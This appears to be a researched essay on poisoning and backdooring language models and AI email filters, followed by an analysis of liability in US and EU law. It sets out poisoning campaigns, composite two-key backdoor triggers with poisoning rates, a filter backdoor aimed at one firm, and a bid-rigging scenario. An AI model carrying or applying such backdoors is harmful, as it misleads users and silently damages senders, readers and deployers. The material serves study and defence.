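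Search Assist evidently found this claim in a search. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, its answer cited a false article from a site called WKNA49, next to an unrelated report from ABC News. AdNews says that the model "absorbed" the claim, which suggests that it learned it in training. Search Assist repeated the story, including invented details about the politician Robert F. Kennedy Jr., though human readers can see that it is a joke. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and corrected the answer. AdNews says only that the false answer appeared "for some time". The closest thing to a trigger was a question about whether the president was dead, and the only documented harm is the false answer itself. Reddit has taken no action against the group, which it regards as obvious satire.

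One person can feed false material to chatbots in use. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) describes how a writer published a false web page about his own talent for eating hot dogs, and within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating it. The chatbots must have looked the page up, despite the post's title, because a day is far too short to train and release a new model. Even a comment on someone else's page may be enough. A researcher told 404 Media that short snippets of planted text could make AI agents produce spam or scam content "pretty consistently".

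Another project, Poison Fountain, targets AI training by asking website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Futurism reports a claim that its members work for major US AI companies. The project aims to make models worse in general, so it doesn't need a trigger. If it succeeded, a model's overall performance would drop, which developers would be more likely to notice than a backdoor.

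### Does a propagandist need a backdoor?

Propagandists arguably don't need a backdoor. Any capable model will write false or slanted text if they find the right instructions, and they can open social media accounts and have a program post it as comments and replies. If they want other people's chatbots to repeat a claim, they can publish it and wait for the chatbots to find it in a search. Each of these methods is easier to arrange than a backdoor.

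According to InternetUA, OpenAI has banned accounts connected with Rybar, a Russian network, that used ChatGPT to produce material for influence campaigns. An ordinary commercial chatbot was good enough for their purpose. Relying on a company that can see what its customers write exposed the operators to a ban, but they could avoid that risk by running a free model on their own computers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* also points out that hostile groups routinely use AI for mundane tasks such as translation and writing phishing messages.

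The argument leaves out who appears to be speaking. A new account has no reputation and few followers, whereas people ask Grok questions because they expect useful answers. Nobody would ask a stranger's bot Golbeck's test question, "is this true?" It is less certain that coming from Grok makes a false claim more convincing, since readers in the experiments described earlier trusted an article about as much when they thought ChatGPT had written it as when they thought a person had. Grok's existing audience matters more, because whoever changed its instructions didn't have to attract any followers.

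A backdoor would also make the culprit harder to identify. xAI could date the change to Grok's prompt to within minutes, and the Search Assist answer cited the page its false information came from. A slanted reply from a backdoored model carries no such evidence, and the deployer might mistake it for a hallucination. This advantage would be greatest for an insider. xAI now publishes Grok's prompts, so an employee who wanted to slant its answers for months would run less risk by tampering with the training data than by changing the prompt, provided few colleagues check that data.

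By contrast, someone who poisons a model from outside has very little control. He can't know which developers will collect his text or when they will release a model trained on it, and by then his message may be out of date. Greene and Shapiro stress that propaganda narratives, the political situation and the models are constantly changing, and nobody can plant a lie in 2026 about an event that takes place in 2027. The attacker would do better to target something lasting, such as a party, a company or a vaccine. Even then, later training on clean data may remove most of the slant, as Graf and colleagues found, and the trigger may fire too rarely to matter or so often that people notice.

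A backdoor's main advantage is that it could last. Suppose that a false claim in search results survives for three days before someone corrects it, that a backdoored model stays in use for 180 days, and that the same number of people see the false answer each day. One successful backdoor then reaches as many people as 60 successful web pages. If both cost the same, the backdoor is the better choice when its chance of success is more than one-sixtieth of the web page's, but web pages are cheaper. The Pravda network published about 10,000 articles a day in 2024, so it could still succeed if chatbots ignored thousands of its pages for each one they picked up, and it could change its claims every morning.

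Graf and colleagues modelled their attacker on the operators of social media bots, who control many accounts but have only an ordinary visitor's access to websites. Comments that bots post for human readers may also end up in training data, so a propagandist may be able to influence both people and models with the same text. The likely result is a general slant like the one in Chinese state media, rather than a hidden trigger, which takes more planning and requires text that would usually make poor propaganda for people.

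A backdoor is most useful to an attacker when bots and planted web pages won't work. A city council or a hospital, for example, might build an assistant on a downloaded model and let it answer only from the organization's own documents, without web access. An outsider could not post replies in the assistant's name or plant a page for it to find, but he could offer the organization an altered model. He would also have to persuade it to choose his model over the original. Mithril Security did not show it could do this, since it used a misspelled name and its model had only about 40 downloads.

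## Who bears the harm and who can recover it

The court cases described here concern chatbots that gave false answers and filters that lost genuine email. None involved a backdoor, but they show which party bore the loss. A backdoor would make recovery harder because the victim may never notice that a reply was false or an email was missing, and because the attacker is usually not the company the victim dealt with.

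| Party | What it can lose | Would it notice? | Could it prove a backdoor? | Who might have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of a false reply | Money, health, an informed vote | Only by checking elsewhere | Hardly ever, but may only need to prove that the reply was false | The deployer |
| Person the reply is about | Reputation, customers | If a reader tells them or they ask the chatbot | Hardly ever | The deployer, in some countries |
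| Sender of a lost email | A sale, a donation, a contract | Often sees only silence | Could find the trigger, but not who planted it | Usually only the attacker |
| Recipient of a lost email | A deadline, an appointment, a better offer | When someone mentions the email | Only with the filter operator's help | The filter's supplier, if the contract allows |
| Deployer | Compensation, customers | Its logs may look normal | If it has the weights and the original model | The model's supplier, if the contract allows |
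| Model's supplier | Reputation, the cost of retraining | Perhaps in an audit | Better placed than anyone else | The attacker |
| The public | Fair elections and tenders | Rarely | No | Nobody, though regulators can impose fines |

### Readers who act on a false reply

After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for them up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. According to another page on the same website, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay the C$650.88 difference plus interest and fees, a total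 of C$812.02.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. This required showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been negligent in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of the company's website, and that customers did not have to check one part of a website against another.

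Moffatt won without having to explain why Air Canada's chatbot was wrong, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A customer misled by a backdoored chatbot could therefore win the same kind of claim without knowing that backdoors exist. The customer would need a record of the conversation, like Moffatt's screenshot, because asking the question again without the trigger would produce the correct answer.

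A better-prepared deployer might defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care, for example by choosing a well-known model and testing it before use. A backdoored model is built to pass such tests. If the defence succeeded, the reader would bear the loss even though neither party had been careless.

The tribunal based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. Someone who reads a false reply on a public account, as many people did when Grok's instructions changed, may have no such relationship with the deployer. A voter who changes sides because of a slanted answer also has no financial loss that a tribunal could refund.

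### People whom a false reply is about

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI over a ChatGPT reply to a journalist that described a lawsuit as accusing Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The lawsuit contained no such accusation. A Georgia court dismissed Walters's claim on three grounds, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). A backdoor would affect each ground differently.

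The first ground was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the document he had linked to, and OpenAI's terms stated that its answers could be wrong. He also knew about the real lawsuit. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that he recognised within 90 minutes that the accusation was a hallucination. This ground would be weaker if a backdoored model gave a plausible answer to someone without such knowledge.

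The second ground was fault, where a backdoor would probably help the company. Walters had not shown what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors. The court refused to treat releasing a product known to make mistakes as negligence in itself. A victim of a backdoor would have to show which checks a careful company makes, and the available checks miss many backdoors. Because Walters was a public figure on the subject of gun rights, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or knew it probably was. A company that doesn't know its model has a backdoor can hardly know that a particular reply is false. Politicians, who are obvious targets for a slanted model, have to meet the same standard.

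Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him. He also had not asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a court can award punitive damages. Someone who discovers a false reply therefore has a legal reason to report it at once. A report also makes it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know.

In a similar case that has gone further, Google failed in July 2026 to have a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling means only that the case continues. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice "sensational" and describes the chatbot as alledgedly revealing its maker's wrongdoing. If courts accept a model's statements about its maker as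 evidence, a backdoor could produce false evidence, since an attacker can train a model to falsely accuse the company that runs it.

German courts have been more willing to hold the company responsible. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat certain false claims about two publishing companies (PPC Land, *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, 2026). The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor, writing for the German broadcaster DW, reports that the court rejected this argument because the overview was a self-contained statement with no sign that it might be unreliable. Google had to pay 80% of the legal costs and said it would appeal. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI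 Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that by October, two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech.

The Munich court's reasoning doesn't quite fit a backdoored model. PC Gamer's *Google claims most users know information generated with AI should not be* quotes a translation in which the court holds Google responsible because "it alone has influence" over the AI and its algorithms. An outsider who had poisoned the model would have influence too. Still, an injunction is aimed at whoever can stop the harm, and only Google could correct the answers. Even after an injunction, a company that didn't know about the backdoor might block one false sentence while the model kept making the same accusation in other words.

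Defamation claims also require an identifiable victim. Under the Georgia rule, a reader must be able to understand the statement as describing facts about the plaintiff. A model that is hostile to followers of a religion or to people with a certain illness may harm the whole group without giving any member a defamation claim.

### A trigger that selects its victims

An attacker can also choose which users receive the bad output. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built backdoors meant to act only when two keys were in their proper places, one in the instruction given to the model and one in the text it works on.

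A model trained only on examples with both keys tends to react to either key alone. The researchers therefore added "negative" examples, in which a key was missing or in the wrong place and the answer was correct. In one test, the models sorted short messages by emotion, and the attacker wanted them to choose a particular label. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

| Examples with both keys, as a share of the training data | Attacker's label when both keys were present | Attacker's label when only the key in the text was present |
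|---|---|---|
| 0% (no backdoor) | 16.5% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| 3% | 100% | 1.7% |

The second column includes messages for which the attacker's label was correct, and the third leaves them out. With 3% poisoning, the backdoor did not spill over by this measure, since the clean model chose the wrong label slightly more often than the backdoored one. With 1%, it spilled over badly. Suppose 1,000 requests contain both keys and another 5,000 contain only the key in the text. The 1% backdoor would produce the attacker's label for about 280 of the first group and 840 of the second, so most of the people affected would not be the intended victims.

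This precision requires a lot of control over training. There were five kinds of negative examples, each as numerous as the examples with both keys, so at a poisoning rate of 3%, the altered data equalled 18% of the original training set. The researchers assumed the attacker was the model's supplier. The attack also needed more poison on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, where it worked only 50% of the time at a rate of 5% and every time at 10%.

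Huang and colleagues suggest two uses but did not test them. In a translation system, the key in the instruction could be the name of a language, so the backdoor would harm only people who use that language. The key could also be the name of a voice assistant, so the backdoor would act only inside that product. Anyone who tested the model in another language or outside the product would see nothing wrong.

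The same design might work in a phishing filter. If one key were the name of the organisation in the filter's instructions and the other were the name of a firm that writes to it, the filter would stop the firm's email from reaching that organisation but let it through everywhere else. The supplier could cite hundreds of satisfied customers as evidence that the filter works.

### Senders whose email disappears

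The Republican National Committee (RNC), which runs the US Republican Party's political operations, sued Google in October 2022 because Gmail was putting nearly all of its end-of-month fundraising emails in spam folders. The RNC said it had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars in donations. Google does not report whether a message reaches the inbox, according to *Republican National Committee v. Google, Inc* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2023). The RNC knew its emails were going to spam because it paid a marketing firm to track them, which few small senders would do.

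The RNC also ran an experiment much like the insertion tests for backdoors. It sent two sets of emails that had the same text and sender and differed only in which version of its donation page they linked to. One set reached inboxes at the normal rate, and Gmail sent almost all of the other set to spam. The RNC conceded that this suggested the message was not why Gmail filtered its emails. A sender who ran such a test on a backdoored filter could find the trigger but still be unable to prove that anyone had planted it. If the trigger was trivial, the result might even look like proof of an innocent fault.

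Google relied on section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act. Part (A) protects a provider that acts voluntarily and in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". In 2023 the district court accepted that objectionable material could include marketing emails, even when recipients had signed up for them. It also found that the RNC had offered only speculation about bad faith. The study of campaign emails gave some evidence, but the researchers had not attributed a motive to Google.

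In *Enigma Software Group v. Malwarebytes*, an earlier case about security software, the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit) ruled that blocking driven by hostility to a competitor does not count as restricting "objectionable" material. A filter company that planted a backdoor against its own rival would therefore lose the law's protection. But if an outsider planted it, the hostility would be the outsider's, and the filter company would have acted in good faith. A sender might reply that the company never "considered" the email objectionable, because the attacker made that decision. None of these rulings addresses that argument.

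The RNC amended its complaint to add that the problem had stopped once it sued. In July 2024, the court decided that this timing made bad faith plausible enough to defeat the immunity at that stage. Goldman explains in *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection* that the court still dismissed the case because the RNC had no valid claim under California law. One reason was that Gmail users could still find the emails in their spam folders, so the practice had not substantially injured them. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a filter that deletes messages.

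In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit agreed in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), mainly because the RNC was not a Gmail user. Google filtered email as a service to its users and had no "special relationship" with people who wrote to them. The judges accepted that harm to the RNC was arguably foreseeable, but the RNC had shown little certainty about how much it lost or whether Google had caused the loss. They also thought that a duty of care towards senders could discourage useful filtering. The decision applies California law and is not a binding precedent, but almost any sender of a lost email would have the same problem.

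Goldman, a law professor, welcomed the outcome but criticised the 2024 ruling on immunity. He argues that spammers can always make up a claim of bad faith, and that email providers need a quick way to end such cases. The concern is reasonable, since a provider that had to defend every blocked message in court would block fewer of them. But the evidence of a backdoor is in the filter, which the sender can't examine. If the court dismisses the case at the start, the sender can never ask for that evidence, so a rule that quickly ends spammers' lawsuits will also end those of the occasional sender harmed by a real backdoor.

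### Recipients and the filters they chose

When an email is lost, its recipients can also lose the chance to act on it. In March 2014, a Florida court ordered the Emerald Coast Utilities Authority to pay the other side's legal fees, which LMICK's *Failure to Risk Manage Spam Email Costs Firm Opportunity to Appeal* puts at up to $1 million. The court clerk emailed the order to the authority's lawyers, but their filter apparently classified it as spam and deleted it, and they missed the deadline to appeal.

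The lawyers asked the court to reissue the order to restart the deadline. Midpage's case summary, *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017), reports that the clerk's logs showed the law firm's server had accepted the email without an error message, which the court treated as delivery. The firm had set its filter to delete suspected spam without notice, kept no logs or backups, and did not check the court's list of filings. The court refused the request, and Florida's First District Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in August 2017, according to ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails is blamed*.

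According to The Law for Lawyers Today (2017), the firm had ignored its own consultant, who advised against that setting and recommended an outside filtering service and an online backup costing $700 to $1,200 a year. The court called the result "a defective e-mail system without any safeguards or oversight". If an appeal had a 20% chance of saving the client $1 million, losing the right to appeal would cost the client $200,000 on average. A $1,200 backup that prevented the loss would then be worth buying if the yearly risk of losing that right were above 0.6%.

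The ruling left the loss with the client, who had not chosen the filter. The client might be able to recover it from the lawyers in a separate claim, but the court that sent the email owed nothing. In an older case involving another law firm's spam filter, a lawyer quoted in ABC News' *Overzealous Spam Filter Proves Costly for Lawyers* expected a judge's order to cost the firm several thousand dollars.

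A backdoor might have changed the result in Florida, but only if the firm had been more careful, because the judges objected to its deliberate choice to save money. One of the precedents they cited distinguishes a defective internal system from a system "gone awry", and a well-run filter with a hidden backdoor looks more like the second. The firm would still have to explain why nobody had checked the court's list, which would have shown the order even if the email was lost. Most genuine email has no such public record where a patient could find a clinic's missing letter or a customer could find a missing offer.

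### Deployers and their suppliers

In *Moffatt*, the airline paid for its chatbot's mistake. A deployer that had to pay because of a backdoor would want to recover the money from the model's supplier, but it would first have to discover the backdoor. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, assume a deployer that downloads a model and checks only how well it writes on ordinary inputs. That deployer's tests would show a good model, so it would have no reason to complain.

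If the deployer did discover the backdoor, its claim against the supplier would depend mostly on the contract. A paid supplier may have promised certain security measures, but software contracts often limit damages to about a year's fees. People who publish free models usually disclaim all responsibility in the licence. The deployer would also need evidence. If it deleted the backdoored model after replacing it with a clean version, it may have destroyed the only proof that the fault came from the supplier.

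The supplier may also be a victim, if it trained the model in good faith on web pages or purchased data that someone else had poisoned. In that case it is the only party with the data, the weights and the earlier versions, so it has the best chance of tracing the attacker. It also has the least incentive to publish its findings, because every deployer and injured reader could use them against it.

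### What the European rules cover

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer of a defective component, such as a language model inside an email filter, can be liable too.

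Several of its provisions would help the victim of a backdoor. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a company could not escape liability by blaming the person who poisoned its model. The victim would also not have to find the backdoor to establish a defect. Article 9 lets a court order the company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

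Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. No existing scan can prove a model safe, so a manufacturer could argue that its backdoor was undiscoverable. The victim could answer that the test is what the most advanced knowledge made possible, and that researchers have found many backdoors by comparing a model with its original version. Member states may remove this defence, so the outcome could differ between countries.

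Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used professionally. They cannot claim for financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy alone. If a filter hid a clinic's urgent letter and the delay made a patient seriously ill, the patient could claim for the illness and the resulting loss of earnings, but an applicant whose job offer was hidden could not claim the lost salary under the Directive.

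It is unclear whether the Directive covers harm from false replies. According to its preamble, information is not a product, so content such as the text of an e-book falls outside it. A company whose chatbot recommended a harmful drug could argue that the recommendation was only information. The patient would argue that the software was defective because it produced the recommendation. Courts have not yet ruled on this question under the new law. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such a model into a commercial product can still be liable for that product.

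The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) is designed to prevent attacks rather than compensate for them. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against "data poisoning" of training data and "model poisoning" of pre-trained components. Article 10 adds requirements for the quality and origin of training data. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

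Most email filters and chatbots are not high-risk under the Act. The high-risk list includes systems designed to filter job applications, but not ordinary spam filters that lose applications by mistake. It also includes systems intended to influence how people vote. A general chatbot with a political backdoor would probably not qualify, because the attacker, not the provider, intended to influence votes. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties, including adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity. These could reduce the risk of poisoning, although the article that imposes them does not mention poisoning.

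If a developer planted the backdoor itself, it might fall under the Act's ban on AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The penalty would again be a fine, which goes to public funds, and the Act gives victims no right to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability law in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so claims for purely financial losses still depend on each country's own law.

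### One lost bid

Suppose a city council asks for bids to repair a school. A building firm emails an offer of $480,000, on which it would make a profit of $40,000. The council's email filter has a backdoor triggered by the firm's name, so it quarantines the offer as phishing. The only other bid, for $500,000, comes from the bidder who planted the backdoor, and the council accepts it. The building firm loses its $40,000 profit, and taxpayers pay $20,000 more for the repair.

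At first, the builder knows only that it wasn't chosen. It may become suspicious if the council publishes the winning price. It asks about its bid, and an administrator finds the email in quarantine with a label that doesn't explain the decision. The builder can then send pairs of test emails, as the RNC did, and may discover that its name causes the problem. The builder's server log shows that the council's server accepted the bid before the deadline.

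In the United States, the builder would have little chance of recovering its loss from the company that runs the filter. Section 230 probably protects that company because it acted in good faith. Even without that immunity, the builder's claim would be weak because it was not the company's customer. The builder has an advantage over the RNC in that the two prices show its loss fairly precisely, but under the reasoning in the *RNC* case, that would not be enough to create a duty of care.

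A claim against the council would depend on the rules for public contracts, because a private customer could usually ignore an offer without needing a reason. The Florida court's view that an email is delivered when the server accepts it would help the builder argue that its bid arrived on time, but that case was about court orders. If the mistake came to light before the council signed the contract, the council might agree to consider the bid. Once the work had begun, the builder would need a rule that entitled it to money.

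The council has a contract with the filtering company. If the council pays $12,000 a year and the contract limits damages to one year's fees, it can recover at most $12,000 of its $20,000 loss. It would first have to show that the company broke a promise, which is difficult if the contract says that no filter is perfect.

In the European Union, the Product Liability Directive would not help the builder either, because the builder is a company, it lost profit rather than property, and the bid was professional data that the filter hid but did not destroy. The AI Act's rules on poisoning would not apply to an ordinary email filter, even after December 2027. The builder would have to rely on national law, where its best claim would again be against the rival.

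The rival caused the whole $60,000 loss and is the only party that could not defend itself by citing good faith or the lack of a contract. In California, the builder would have to show that the rival interfered with its business through an act that was wrongful in itself. Breaking into the filtering company's systems would surely qualify. Sending the council spam that mentioned the builder, so that the filter learned to block the name, is less clearly unlawful. If the spam came from throwaway accounts, the builder and the council might never find out whom to sue.
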